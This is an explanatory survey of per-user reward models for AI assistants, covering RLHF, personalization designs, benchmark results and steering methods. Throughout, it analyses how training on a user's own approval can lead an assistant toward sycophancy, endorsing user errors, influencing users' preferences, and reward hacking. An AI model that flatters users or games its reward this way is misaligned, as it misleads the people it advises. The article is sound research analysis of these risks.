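# Per-user reward models: training an AI assistant on the approval of the person it advises

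## Who rates a chatbot's answers, and what an outside rater prevents

A per-user reward model is a program that learns one person's preferences from their choices and uses them to score the answers an AI assistant gives that person. Developers already use reward models to train assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, but these usually learn from many people's choices and apply the same standard to everyone. A per-user model is attractive because people want different things from an assistant, and an average of their tastes may suit none of them very well.

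With a per-user reward model, the person who takes the advice also judges it. Training on that person's approval may produce sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user when the facts or the user's own interests call for something else. Over time, it may also produce an echo chamber, in which the user mostly hears their own views and encounters fewer others. How serious these concerns are depends on what outside raters ordinarily prevent.

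### From comparisons to a trained assistant

Developers ordinarily train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which teaches a model to produce answers that people rate highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, applied RLHF to the language model GPT-3. Contractors first wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate. RLHF itself consisted of the three steps that followed.

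OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to compare answers to prompts, most of which its customers had typed into a test interface. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine answers. Ranking is efficient because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 separate comparisons.

Next, a reward model learns from the comparisons. It is a language model altered to read a prompt and an answer and return a single number. The last step trains the policy, the model that writes the answers. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for differing from the starting model limits how much the policy can change to raise its score. No human rates anything at this stage, and the 31,000 prompts that OpenAI used for it had no human labels.

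The link between choices and scores is a formula called the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and the sigmoid of 1.5 is about 0.82, so the model predicts that a rater will pick A about 82 times in 100. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters, as Lambert points out in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the rater in the example picks A, the penalty is 0.20. If the rater picks B, the penalty is 1.70, and the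 adjustment pushes the two scores closer together.

The scores predict how a particular group of people would judge a particular range of answers, and the predictions can be quite good. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the early account of the method from Claude's developer Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) compared score differences with raters' choices. They found that reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons matched the formula very well, but that this reliability broke down as training drove the scores much higher.

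In ordinary RLHF, the reward r depends only on the prompt and the answer. Raters often disagree (OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time), and the score then settles on some compromise between them. A per-user reward model makes r also depend on who is asking. From a purely statistical standpoint this is an improvement, because some of the disagreement that looked like noise reflects differences in taste.

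Developers now mix human comparisons with training data that models generate from written specifications. But according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), human feedback is still central to this stage of training, so it still matters who gives it.

### The case for a judge who is somebody else

OpenAI's contractors had to infer what a customer wanted from the prompt alone, and they skipped prompts they could not understand. Ouyang and colleagues list this as a limitation, because the contractors were not the users and could interpret a prompt differently from what its author meant. If satisfying users were all that mattered, the obvious remedy would be to ask the users.

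*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to hesitate about per-user reward models in the discussion that follows its experiments with simulated users. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so training can teach it only tricks that work on average across all annotators, not ones that exploit the peculiarities of individuals. This is the argument for rater separation, in which the person who rates an answer is not the person the assistant was talking to.

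Averaging across raters can discourage gushing even when some raters reward it. In an invented example, a gushing answer scores 2 points higher than a plain one with one rater in ten, and half a point lower with the other nine. If nothing in the conversation reveals which kind of rater will score the answer, gushing changes the policy's expected score by 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.25, and training discourages it. If something does reveal it, the best-scoring policy gushes for the one in ten who prefer it, gaining the full 2 points, and stays plain with everyone else, even though the raters' preferences are the same in both cases.

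The protection depends on how much raters differ from one another, and the OpenAI work hints that they do not differ much. Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the unseen raters and 72.4% on the raters who had supplied the training data, so most of what a reward model learns from one set of contractors carries over to another. That is reassuring if one fears a model shaped by a few people's quirks, but much less so if a weakness for flattery carries over too. Users at large may well vary more than these contractors, who all came through the same two vendors, and those who supplied the training data had passed the same screening test.

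Using an outside rater limits the model's influence over its judge as well as its information about them. A persuasive falsehood can still fool the rater on the spot, but the rater does not act on the advice or come back the next day with a follow-up question, and their next task will probably be a stranger's prompt. OpenAI's training procedure limited this influence further by ending each episode after one prompt, one answer and one score, and by keeping the reward model fixed until the developers chose to collect new comparisons. An answer therefore could not earn any later reward for changing somebody's mind.

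A per-user reward gives up both protections. The score reflects one user's tastes, so a policy that learns to score well in effect learns about that user, including what they are susceptible to. The user also reads every answer, perhaps for years, and may come to like what the assistant tends to supply. If the developer keeps refitting the reward to the user's latest choices, an answer that shifts those choices toward what the assistant usually supplies raises the scores of later answers. A reward structure under which changing the rater raises the score is called an influence incentive. If the developer instead fits the reward once and then freezes it, the user may still change, but the change does not raise the score.

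Williams and colleagues draw the same conclusion in a footnote. They expect the effects they studied would only get worse if each user had a separately trained component of the model, but they did not train such a model.

### Outside raters, pooled users and the single user

Many current training methods fall between using ratings from hired strangers and using a reward based only on the user's own approval. Evidence about one method does not necessarily apply to another.

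Outside raters have no stake in the conversations whose answers they compare. Raters are still usually paid. Lambert writes in *Preference Data* that professional workforces generate the datasets for the most popular models, generally through specialised vendors and at a cost that can run into millions of dollars. But paid raters are not always outsiders, as Anthropic's early data will show.

With pooled user feedback, the people who use the product rate its answers. They click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or choose between two answers on the screen. The developer combines the clicks to train one model for everyone, so the reward model still averages over many users. Williams and colleagues list the reasons a developer might want this: the data are free, user satisfaction is close to what the business is already trying to increase, and user feedback may lead to answers better suited to each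 person.

Averaging ratings across users does not restore the protection of an outside rater, because each judge also wrote the prompt, and the conversation is full of clues about them. A pooled reward model can learn that people who write in a certain anxious way approve of reassurance. A policy trained on its scores can then learn to reassure only those people, even if the system stores no names or profiles.

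The remaining case is a per-user reward model, which the developer fits to one user's own feedback, so no other user's disapproval offsets that person's approval. Suppose someone likes being told that every business plan they have is brilliant. Their approval would be a small part of the pooled evidence about how to answer people who show off business plans, but it would be all of the evidence for a reward model fitted to them alone.

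### Separation was never complete

The people who rate an assistant's answers have not always been impartial. Bai and colleagues collected their data from crowdworkers who were chatting with the model. A worker asked for help with any text-based task, saw two answers at each turn, and picked the more helpful and honest one. The conversation then continued from there. The researchers instructed workers to ask themselves whether a response was a reasonable attempt to help *them*. At one stage, about 20 prolific workers produced roughly 80% of the data. Williams and colleagues treat raters who chat with the model as the main exception to their argument, since these raters reveal information about themselves as they talk.

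This setup still differed from a personal reward. Anthropic paid the workers, pooled their comparisons into one model for everyone, and strongly warned them against rewarding false statements. The warning had limited effect. Workers often preferred answers containing web addresses that did not work, though Bai and colleagues remark that these must be among the easiest lies to catch.

They tried a form of outside rating by having workers review each other's conversations, but the results were of little use. Reviewers tended to agree less with workers who brought up difficult subjects, because choosing between two sophisticated answers is hard. A low agreement rate could therefore mean that a worker was either careless or ambitious.

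Using a separate rater also poses a practical problem, which Lambert explains. In a conversation of several turns, somebody has to choose an answer before the next message can be written, and the person writing the messages is the only one there. Requiring a separate rater therefore makes it nearly impossible to collect such conversations live. Whether a separate rater is worth that difficulty is unsettled. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes John Schulman, one of the researchers behind OpenAI's 2022 paper, who calls the choice between the same rater and a different one "important and understudied" and thinks that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the messages and rates the answers. This is an informed hunch from someone who had seen a lot of this data, but he gave no measurement to support it.

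Raters who are independent of the user can still reward flattery. The classic evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which studied assistants that are now several generations old. The researchers wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 common misconceptions and asks for a comment. Crowdworkers then chose between an answer that corrected the user, with an explanation, and one that agreed convincingly. The workers had not written the prompts and did not hold the misconceptions, which the researchers expected to make their judgments more reliable. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder to spot. The reward model behind Claude 2 showed a similar weakness, scoring the flattering answer above the explained correction 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

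The test was severe. To find the flattering answers, the researchers drew 4,096 samples for each misconception and kept the one that an earlier reward model scored highest, and they did not let the crowdworkers look anything up. Ordinary flattery is less polished, and ordinary raters can use a search engine. Still, the result shows that raters can share a weakness, which rater separation does not protect against.

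The same paper also found, across 15,000 comparisons, that matching the user's stated or implied beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer a rater would choose, although no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points. The comparisons came from the Anthropic dataset, where raters judged their own conversations, so the finding applies to people partly in the user's position rather than to outsiders. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), which made a larger comparison, also found that the average preference for agreement was weak.

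In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse mathematically how training an assistant against a reward learned from raters' comparisons can amplify a weak bias in those comparisons. In their account, training pushes the model towards endorsing the user's belief if, among the answers it would have given before this training, those that endorse the belief tend to score higher. The argument does not depend on who the raters were, so it applies to hired strangers too.

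The right baseline for a per-user reward model is an assistant that already flatters somewhat, because even strangers reward some flattery. The comparison should measure how much worse the flattery gets when the user is also the judge. Ideally, a study would have both the asker and a stranger judge the same answers to the same questions, train an assistant on each set of judgments, and compare the two assistants. Without such a study, the difference has to be estimated from studies that mostly examined something slightly different.

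## How a reward model is fitted to one person

If half of an assistant's users like formal answers and half like casual ones, the formal answer wins about half the time in their pooled choices. A single reward model then gives both styles nearly the same score, so the assistant gets no guidance about which to use with whom. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) uses a case like this to explain how one reward can fail both groups.

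When groups of raters with different preferences are unequal in size, a single reward model favours the larger group. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) prove in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* that a single model flexible enough to fit its data exactly will predict, for each pair of answers, the share of raters who chose each one. If 70 raters in 100 picked the long summary, the model predicts a 0.70 probability that any given person would pick it, and an assistant trained on its scores learns to write long summaries for everybody. This prediction is much less accurate for the 30 who always want a short summary than for the other 70, and the gap grows with the size of the majority.

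Li and colleagues accept that a shared reward may be reasonable for qualities such as factuality and safety, on which people mostly want the same thing. Unlike accuracy, formality is clearly a matter of taste. A liking for being told one is right is harder to classify, because it looks like a taste in the data but can easily conflict with accuracy. Most of the designs below don't address this problem, because they fit whatever varies between people.

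### Borrowing from other people

A per-user reward model puts the user into the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(user u picks A over B) = sigmoid(r_u(x, A) − r_u(x, B))

Here x is the prompt and r_u(x, A) is the score of answer A for user u. r_u is fitted like an ordinary reward model, except that it has to predict the user's own choices.

Each user makes only a few choices from which a model can learn. The largest public record of real people's individual preferences is probably PRISM, in which about 1,500 participants from 75 countries talked to chatbots and rated the answers. Lee and colleagues count 5.7 conversations per participant. A language model has so many adjustable parameters that it can fit a handful of choices in many ways, most of which will predict the next choice badly. Nearly every design therefore also uses other people's data, and the designs differ mainly in how much of the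 model is specific to each user.

In the simplest design, the developer trains a separate reward model for each user on that user's comparisons alone, and the models share only the language model they start from. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of methods by researchers at Cambridge and Cohere, tested this design with simulated users. Accuracy rose from 74% with 1,000 training samples to 86% with 100,000, which is more comparisons than a real user will supply.

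A compromise is to sort users into clusters and train one reward model per cluster, so that the model is personal only in being chosen by the user's cluster. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, did this for 21 annotators who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. A shared model correctly predicted 52.1% of choices, and the two cluster models predicted 53.2% and 52.7%. These results are preliminary and come from a small model, and all three figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing.

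Li and colleagues instead gave each user a learned embedding, a set of numbers that goes into the model together with the prompt. In their main version, the embedding is the sum of a part common to all users and a personal offset:

e_u = e_0 + o_u

All other parameters are shared. During training, each comparison counts twice, once with the user's own embedding and once with the common part e_0 alone, so the model also learns a sensible default. A new user gets e_0, and so a non-personalized assistant, until the developer has some of that user's choices to learn an offset from. The original experiments trained the answering model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Dong and colleagues later used the same construction in a reward model.

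An embedding tied to a user's ID cannot be used for people who were not in the training data. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with a latent variable z, a hidden quantity inferred from the user's choices. An encoder network reads a few of the person's comparisons and outputs a probability distribution over z. The reward model then scores answers with r(x, y, z). Training adjusts both networks, which all users share, so that the z inferred for each person predicts that person's other choices, and it penalizes distributions over z that stray far from a standard one.

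Because z comes with a measure of uncertainty, the system can also work out which comparison would be most informative about a new user and ask for that one. Poddar and colleagues report gains of 10 to 25% over earlier methods in predicting preferences on language datasets. Later evaluations have been less favorable. Lee and colleagues cite work finding that when feedback is sparse, the inferred z tends to collapse, meaning it stops carrying information about the individual.

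### Mixing shared components

Several recent designs shrink the personal part to a short list of weights. The developer trains a few reward components on everybody's data, each of which scores answers in its own way, and a user's reward is a weighted sum of them:

r_u(x, y) = w_u,1 φ_1(x, y) + w_u,2 φ_2(x, y) + … + w_u,K φ_K(x, y)

All users share the components φ_1 to φ_K, but each user has their own K weights. One component might reward concision and another formality, although the components are learned in training and have no labels. *LoRe* (2025) is an early version of this design. A dozen choices from one user cannot determine millions of parameters, but they may provide some useful information about two or eight weights.

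The remaining problem is estimating even those few weights from very little data. Lee and colleagues represent each user as a cloud of possible positions in a space of preferences. Every additional comparison shrinks the cloud, and the components nearest to it get the most weight. After three consistent choices, a user's cloud is still wide, so the model treats its estimate of their preferences as rough. Each user's weights must also sum to one, so giving one component more weight leaves less for the others.

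Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, use meta-learning, which here means learning a starting point from which a few choices are enough. They divide each training user's comparisons into a small support set for adapting the weights and a larger query set for checking the result. The inner update starts from the shared weights w_0 and takes a step that makes the support choices more probable:

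w_u = w_0 − α ∇L_u(w_0; support choices)

L_u is the Bradley-Terry penalty for user u, ∇ is its gradient with respect to the weights, and α is the step size. The outer update then changes the starting point so that the adapted weights do better on the choices they have not seen:

w_0 ← w_0 − β ∇ Σ_u L_u(w_u; query choices)

Here the gradient is with respect to w_0, and β is another step size. In effect, the outer update moves the starting weights toward values from which one inner step would have fit these users well. It also adjusts the components, and Cai and colleagues give extra influence to users whose choices the adapted model still predicts badly. For a new user, only the inner update runs. Their system used two components and a single inner step, and adding more components barely helped.

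### Past choices as context, or as temporary weights

A developer can avoid fitting anything for the individual by pasting the user's earlier comparisons into the reward model's input. All users then share the same parameters, and only the input text is personal. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness in this design. The researchers reversed the labels in the user's history, so that every rejected answer became a chosen one and the history described somebody with opposite tastes. About 86% of the predictions that the models had originally got right stayed the same.

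The models did use the history, since including it raised accuracy on one dataset's training examples from 48% to 97%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models learned shortcuts, such as the kinds of question a user had asked before, and made little use of which answers the user had preferred. If so, a reward model of this kind responds to what sort of person the user appears to be, as a pooled reward model can.

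To fix this, they write the person's choices into a small set of temporary parameters, called fast weights, just before scoring. For each past comparison, the system uses the model's internal representations of the two answers to adjust the fast weights, so that answers like the chosen one score higher and answers like the rejected one score lower. The rest of the model is shared between users. The past comparisons can then be left out of the input, which makes scoring about 1.7 times as fast. With fast weights, reversing the labels on those comparisons changed 78% of the predictions that had been right.

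Other kinds of personal text can take the place of comparisons. *PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives one shared model one or two samples of a person's writing and trains it to reason about how closely an answer matches that person's style. The resulting score does not depend on the person's approval. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary reward models became less accurate when given a record of the user's past questions. Accuracy recovered when a separate model first turned the record into a list of points that the user would want an answer to cover.

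### A user who picks the agreeable answer

An invented example shows how the weighted mix handles a taste for agreement. Each answer has two numbers, one for accuracy and one for agreement with the user. An accurate challenge to the user's view is (1, 0), and an error that agrees with the user is (0, 1). The weights fitted to the whole population are (1.0, 0.3), which means people value accuracy a lot and agreement a little. The challenge scores 1.0 and the error 0.3. The sigmoid of the 0.7 difference is 0.67, so the population model predicts that a person will pick the challenge about two times in three.

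For one user, the fitted weights are (0.4, 1.2). The challenge now scores 0.4 and the error 1.2, and the sigmoid of the difference, 0.8, is 0.69. This user's reward model therefore predicts that they will pick the error 69% of the time, and an assistant trained to score well with them will learn to supply it.

The inner update of meta-learning shows how the weights get there. Suppose the starting point is the population's (1.0, 0.3), the step size is 0.5, and the user picks the error over the challenge once. The population model gave that choice a probability of only 0.33, so the update is fairly large:

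(1.0, 0.3) + 0.5 × (1 − 0.33) × (−1, 1) ≈ (0.67, 0.63)

A second choice of the same kind gives about (0.41, 0.89), and the wrong answer now ranks first. Cai and colleagues used far smaller steps, so the example doesn't show how fast a real system would move, but the direction would be the same. Each such choice raises the weight on agreement and lowers the weight on accuracy, even though the user may not have noticed that the answer was wrong.

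The data used for fitting record the user's choices but not the reasons for them. This user may want to be told they are right, or may simply like a warm tone and have seen agreeable answers that also happened to be warm. Suppose we add warmth as a third number, and in every pair the user has judged, the more agreeable answer was also warmer, by the same amount. Then the weights (0.4, 1.2, 0) and (0.4, 0, 1.2) give identical predictions for every past choice, so the data cannot show which weights are right.

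The two weightings predict different choices when the assistant can offer either a warm correction, (1, 0, 1), or a cold endorsement of the mistake, (0, 1, 0). With the weight on agreement, the endorsement wins with probability 0.69. With the weight on warmth, the correction wins with probability 0.83. One such comparison would be very informative, but six ordinary conversations may well not contain one. A system that chooses its own questions, as Poddar and colleagues' can, might in principle find it. Even that comparison would not distinguish a user who wants endorsement from one who cannot recognise the error.

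Keeping part of the reward the same for everyone offers some protection. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes designs that split the reward into a universal component and a user-specific one, so that the model retains shared knowledge about quality. In the example, that could mean fixing the weight on accuracy at 1.0 and fitting only the weight on agreement. If the weight on agreement still came out at 1.2, the agreeable error would win with probability 0.55. The protection is insufficient here because nothing limits the user-specific component.

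The lack of a limit matters most for people who choose consistently. If a user picks the agreeable answer every time, no finite weight fits best, because raising the weight always makes those choices a little more probable. The same mathematics applies to length in an experiment by Li and colleagues, who relabelled ten annotators' data so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. The personalized assistant wrote long summaries for the seven and returned empty answers to the other three, although no answer in the training data was empty.

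Li and colleagues count this as a success because the empty answer is the best one under the reward those choices imply. The derivation is hard to dispute, but it is hard to believe that anyone who picks the shorter of two summaries wants no summary. A developer can stop training early or penalise large weights, but doing so means deciding how far to trust the user's choices, and the user's data does not determine that.

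### Eight methods on three datasets

Papers that introduce a method usually test it on data that suits it, but Dong and colleagues ran eight methods on the same three datasets, using the same 7-billion-parameter language model for most of them. One dataset, P-SOUPS, has six simulated users with deliberately opposed tastes, such as a preference for concise or detailed responses. Another, PersonalLLM, simulates eight users with existing reward models. The third, TL;DR, contains human annotators' comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, from which the researchers kept the five most active annotators.

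The embedding design was the most accurate on all three datasets when it had the most training data. It predicted 86% of choices on P-SOUPS, 88% on PersonalLLM and 68% on TL;DR, compared with 80%, 86% and 62% for separate models, so learning from other users added between two and six percentage points. With only 1,000 samples on P-SOUPS, however, the embedding design predicted 55% of choices and separate models 74%, perhaps because data from users with opposite tastes helps little at first.

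Because of the averaging problem, a model shared by all users got 49% accuracy on P-SOUPS, no better than guessing. On TL;DR, it got 64% and beat the separate models. The TL;DR annotators disagreed about fewer than half of the pairs, and each sided with the majority more than 80% of the time, so a personal model had few individual differences to learn.

PersonalLLM also contains one user who disagrees with the majority two times in three. The shared model predicted 35% of this user's choices, the embedding design 57% and a separate model 71%. Borrowing from other people's choices therefore makes predictions less accurate for somebody with unusual tastes. Averages tend to hide this argument for personalization, but it also means that the designs that follow an unusual person most faithfully give the least weight to other people's judgments.

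Dong and colleagues tested methods for new users with 30, 100 or 300 comparisons. The best was Group Preference Optimization, which trains an extra network across many users to predict a person's preferences from a few examples. It reached 83% with 30 comparisons and 85% with 100, matching a separate model trained on the full data. Training a shared model a little further on the new user's comparisons gave only 71 to 73%, slightly worse than using the shared model unchanged. The users were simulated and had perfectly consistent preferences, so real people would probably need more than 30 comparisons.

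Dong and colleagues also report that personalization can reduce a reward model's safety and reasoning performance by up to 20%. They measured this with RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores safe and correctly reasoned answers above bad ones. They took a reward model that did well on RewardBench, trained it further on each dataset, and tested it again. Their appendix also gives results for the shared model, which affect how to interpret the drop.

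| RewardBench accuracy | Safety, separate models | Safety, shared model | Reasoning, separate models | Reasoning, shared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 92% | 92% | 84% | 84% |
| After P-SOUPS | 82% | 70% | 77% | 58% |
| After PersonalLLM | 88% | 83% | 83% | 75% |
| After TL;DR | 93% | 87% | 84% | 83% |

The shared model lost more than the separate models in every case, so the losses seem to come more from further training on these preference data, particularly data full of contradictions, than from fitting the reward to one person. A developer who personalizes a well-behaved reward model may still lose some safety, and ten points on P-SOUPS is not trivial. But the experiment does not show that personal rewards are less safe than a pooled reward trained on the same choices. RewardBench was also not built to detect a preference for agreeing with a particular user,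 so the table omits the effect most relevant to sycophancy.

### How well the models predict real people

The 2026 papers report steady improvements, but their size depends heavily on whether the users are real. For each test, the table gives the percentage of choices that a shared model and the best personalized model each predicted correctly.

| Test | Users | Shared model | Best personalized model |
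|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, P-SOUPS | simulated | 49 | 86 |
| Wang and colleagues, UF-P-2 | simulated | 49.9 | 75.4 |
| Wang and colleagues, PersonalLLM | simulated | 48.8 | 61.3 |
| Lee and colleagues, PersonalLLM | simulated | 90.4 | 95.3 |
| Dong and colleagues, TL;DR | real | 64 | 68 |
| Cai and colleagues, TL;DR | real | 67.8 | 69.6 |
| Lee and colleagues, PRISM | real | 60.1 | 61.8 |
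| Cai and colleagues, PRISM | real | 64.4 | 65.3 |

Personalization adds between 5 and 37 points with simulated users and between 1 and 4 with real ones. Some of the gain with real users may not come from personalization, because Cai and colleagues' best results use a newer underlying reward model than their shared baseline. With the older model, their gain on PRISM is half a point. Most of the other personalized methods they tried on PRISM did no better than the shared model.

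Figures from different papers are not comparable, even when the dataset has the same name. A shared model scores 90% on PersonalLLM in one row and 49% in another, so the two papers must have built quite different tests from it. Adapting to PersonalLLM's simulated users is not always easy, even though they are weighted mixes of existing reward models, which is exactly the form that the weighted-mix design assumes. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) adapted several models to these users with 50 examples each. Two designs that mix reward components got worse after adapting, while a sparse version of the same idea improved the most.

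There are at least two possible explanations for the small gains with real people. Real users may differ less from one another than simulated ones do, which would leave little to learn. Or they may differ a great deal but make too few choices, and too inconsistently, for current methods to detect the differences. Dong and colleagues point out that simulated users are perfectly consistent, whereas a real person asked the same question twice would probably give the same answer no more than 90% of the time. If the second explanation is right, today's figures are a poor guide to what a product with years of somebody's conversations could learn, because it would have far more data than PRISM.

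Small average gains are only mildly reassuring about flattery. A reward model that has learned little about its user cannot reward many responses that play to their weaknesses, but a liking for agreement may be easier to learn than most tastes because it can show up in conversations about any subject. None of these tests measured this liking separately.

All the accuracy figures measure how often a model picks the answer the user chose. They do not measure whether that choice was good for the user, or how a long series of high-scoring answers would affect the user's beliefs. If a user reliably rewards flattery, a model that predicts this is scored as fully accurate. The researchers used fixed records of past choices, so the users could not change in response to the model.

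Ma and colleagues came closer to testing whether an answer suits a person. For each of 2,830 users, they took one question and a list of points the user wanted covered, then generated one answer that covered the points and one that avoided them. The best score in any subject area was 75.9%, by Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which received no information about the user. Five reward models built for personalization scored between 49% and 68%. The test put these five at a disadvantage because they normally learn from several choices per user and here had only one question for each. Models given no information about the user could beat chance partly because the points people wanted overlap with what makes an answer good for anyone.

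Ma and colleagues also checked whether reward models that do well on their test produce better assistants. They ranked six reward models by test accuracy and by the quality of the answers a small language model gave when steered by each one. The rank correlation, where 1 would mean identical rankings, was 0.26 when the reward model picked the best of 16 answers and 0.37 when it was used to train the language model. They call their test a faithful predictor, and it did beat two older tests, but with six models such correlations are hard to tell from chance. A reward model that predicts someone's choices well may therefore still be poor at steering an assistant toward good answers for that person.

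## How the personal reward steers the assistant, and when the loop closes

A reward model only produces scores. These affect the user when a developer uses them to select or change the assistant's answers, and some methods steer the answers toward high scores much more strongly than others.

### From picking an answer to retraining the assistant

The simplest method is best-of-N sampling. The assistant writes N answers to the same prompt, the personal reward model scores each one, and the user sees the highest-scoring answer. The invented user's reward model gives 1.2 to an error that agrees with them and 0.4 to an accurate challenge. Suppose the unsteered assistant writes the agreeable error 10% of the time and the challenge the other 90%. The user sees the error whenever at least one sample contains it, which happens 34% of the time with four samples (1 − 0.9⁴) and 81% of the time with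 16. Best-of-N can therefore turn an occasional error into the usual answer without training the assistant. But it can only select from what the assistant already writes. If the error appeared once in 1,000 answers, 16 samples would include it 1.6% of the time.

Guided generation applies the reward while the assistant is still writing. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the system takes the most probable next tokens and chooses the one with the highest combined score:

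score(v) = log π(v | x, y) + λ r_u(x, y + v)

Here y is the text so far, π is the probability that the unsteered model gives to token v, and r_u is the personal reward for the text with v added. λ sets how strongly the reward affects the choice of token. Small effects add up over hundreds of tokens, so this method can produce answers that the assistant would almost never have written without steering. It also requires the reward model to score unfinished sentences, although that model's training data usually contain only complete answers.

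In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) consider guided generation one of the few realistic options for a product with many users. Best-of-N makes people wait while the assistant writes the extra answers. Reinforcement learning for each user would take orders of magnitude more computing, and the developer would have to manage separate weights for each person.

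Training takes less compute when it changes only a few weights per user, as when Li and colleagues trained a user embedding into their answering model. They used a version of direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy until the chosen answers have gained more probability than the rejected ones, relative to its starting point. A few user-specific weights can have a large effect, since the model trained this way produced the empty summaries.

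The strongest option is full reinforcement learning on the user's reward, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. In theory, the best policy under that penalty multiplies the odds of the agreeable error over the challenge by e^(0.8/β), where 0.8 is the difference in reward and β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, the error rises from 10% of answers to 20%. With β = 0.1, it rises to 99.7%, and an error that started at one answer in 1,000 would reach 75%, far more than best-of-16 could produce.

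Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Correctness to Preference*, train a single policy for all users this way, with each user's profile as part of its input. Every attempt at a task gets two advantages, which measure how far its reward was above a baseline:

A_total = w_base A_base + w_pers A_pers

The base advantage compares the attempt's general quality with that of other attempts at the same task. The personal advantage uses a baseline that accounts for the same user's past rewards, so users whose scores are usually high don't distort training. On a benchmark of personal-assistant tasks, removing the personal part lowered the personalization score from 4.23 to 3.75 out of 5. Removing the general part lowered it to 3.77, so the general reward seems to help the assistant serve individuals too. Zhang and colleagues call their framework a closed loop, but the loop runs within training.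 The personal reward comes from profiles and behaviour records, and live users' reactions don't update it.

### An accurate reward can steer badly

Rezk and colleagues examined the weak relationship Ma and colleagues had found between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the steered answers. They measured how often the combined score used in guided generation ranked a user's chosen answer above the rejected one, and compared this with the accuracy of the reward alone.

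On the TL;DR summaries, *LoRe*'s accuracy dropped only slightly, from 83% for the reward alone to 81% for the combined score. A method with a small separate network for each user fell from 77% to between 50% and 55%. The language models got 62 to 65% without any reward, so adding that method's reward made the ranking worse. Across methods, the rank correlation between reward-only accuracy and combined-score accuracy was only between 0.08 and 0.31.

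Ranking finished answers is still different from writing good ones. For a test of writing, Rezk and colleagues gave the assistant abstracts by particular researchers and asked for titles, then measured the word overlap with the titles the researchers had actually chosen. They also had each reward model compare the title it had steered with the unsteered one. These are the results for the largest assistant, which had 7 billion parameters:

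| How the assistant was steered | Reward accuracy | Steered title wins, by the same reward | Word overlap with the real title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not steered | – | – | 45.5 |
| Shared reward model | 85% | 99.9% | 46.0 |
| *LoRe* | 66% | 73.7% | 46.0 |
| *LoRe*, trained in alternating steps | 85% | 96.3% | 41.1 |
| Poddar and colleagues' latent variable | 44% | 48.4% | 37.6 |
| Similar past examples from the user, in the prompt | – | – | 48.9 |

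The shared model and *LoRe* differed in accuracy by 19 points, but this had no effect on the titles. The alternating version of *LoRe* scored its own titles as better 96% of the time, although on average they were less like the real ones, and its results varied a lot between runs. Rezk and colleagues attribute such gaps to reward hacking, in which the system finds text that scores highly but isn't what the user wants.

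These results only partly ease the concern about flattery. Today's personal rewards may steer too clumsily to exploit a particular person's weaknesses, but a developer can't check this from the scores a reward model gives to output it steered. The experiment also tested only guided generation, on titles of scientific papers, which leave little room for flattery. The best results came from putting the user's own examples in the prompt, which personalizes the assistant without a per-user reward model.

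### Learning from each choice

A developer can run any of these methods on a reward fitted once and then frozen. In a closed loop, the user's reactions to the assistant's answers keep updating the reward, which then shapes later answers to that user.

*T-POP* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) closes the loop with guided generation. The language model stays frozen, and a small network serves as the user's reward model. When the user asks a question, the system writes two answers in parallel. One follows the current reward as closely as possible. The other gets a bonus for tokens whose estimated value is uncertain, which makes the user's choice between the answers more informative. The user picks one, and the system refits the reward to all of that user's choices so far, using the Bradley-Terry penalty. The new reward then guides later answers.

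The experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o to simulate users, with a fixed instruction to choose answers that were creative, verbose, concise or uplifting. The questions came from existing test sets, and an independent reward model scored how well the answers fitted the requested style. T-POP scored 14.7% higher on average than AMULET, the strongest earlier method, though the two were practically tied on one of the three language models. For the concise style, scores rose sharply over the first 20 choices and peaked after 40 to 60. Giving the reward too much weight lowered scores, which Qu and colleagues also attribute to reward hacking.

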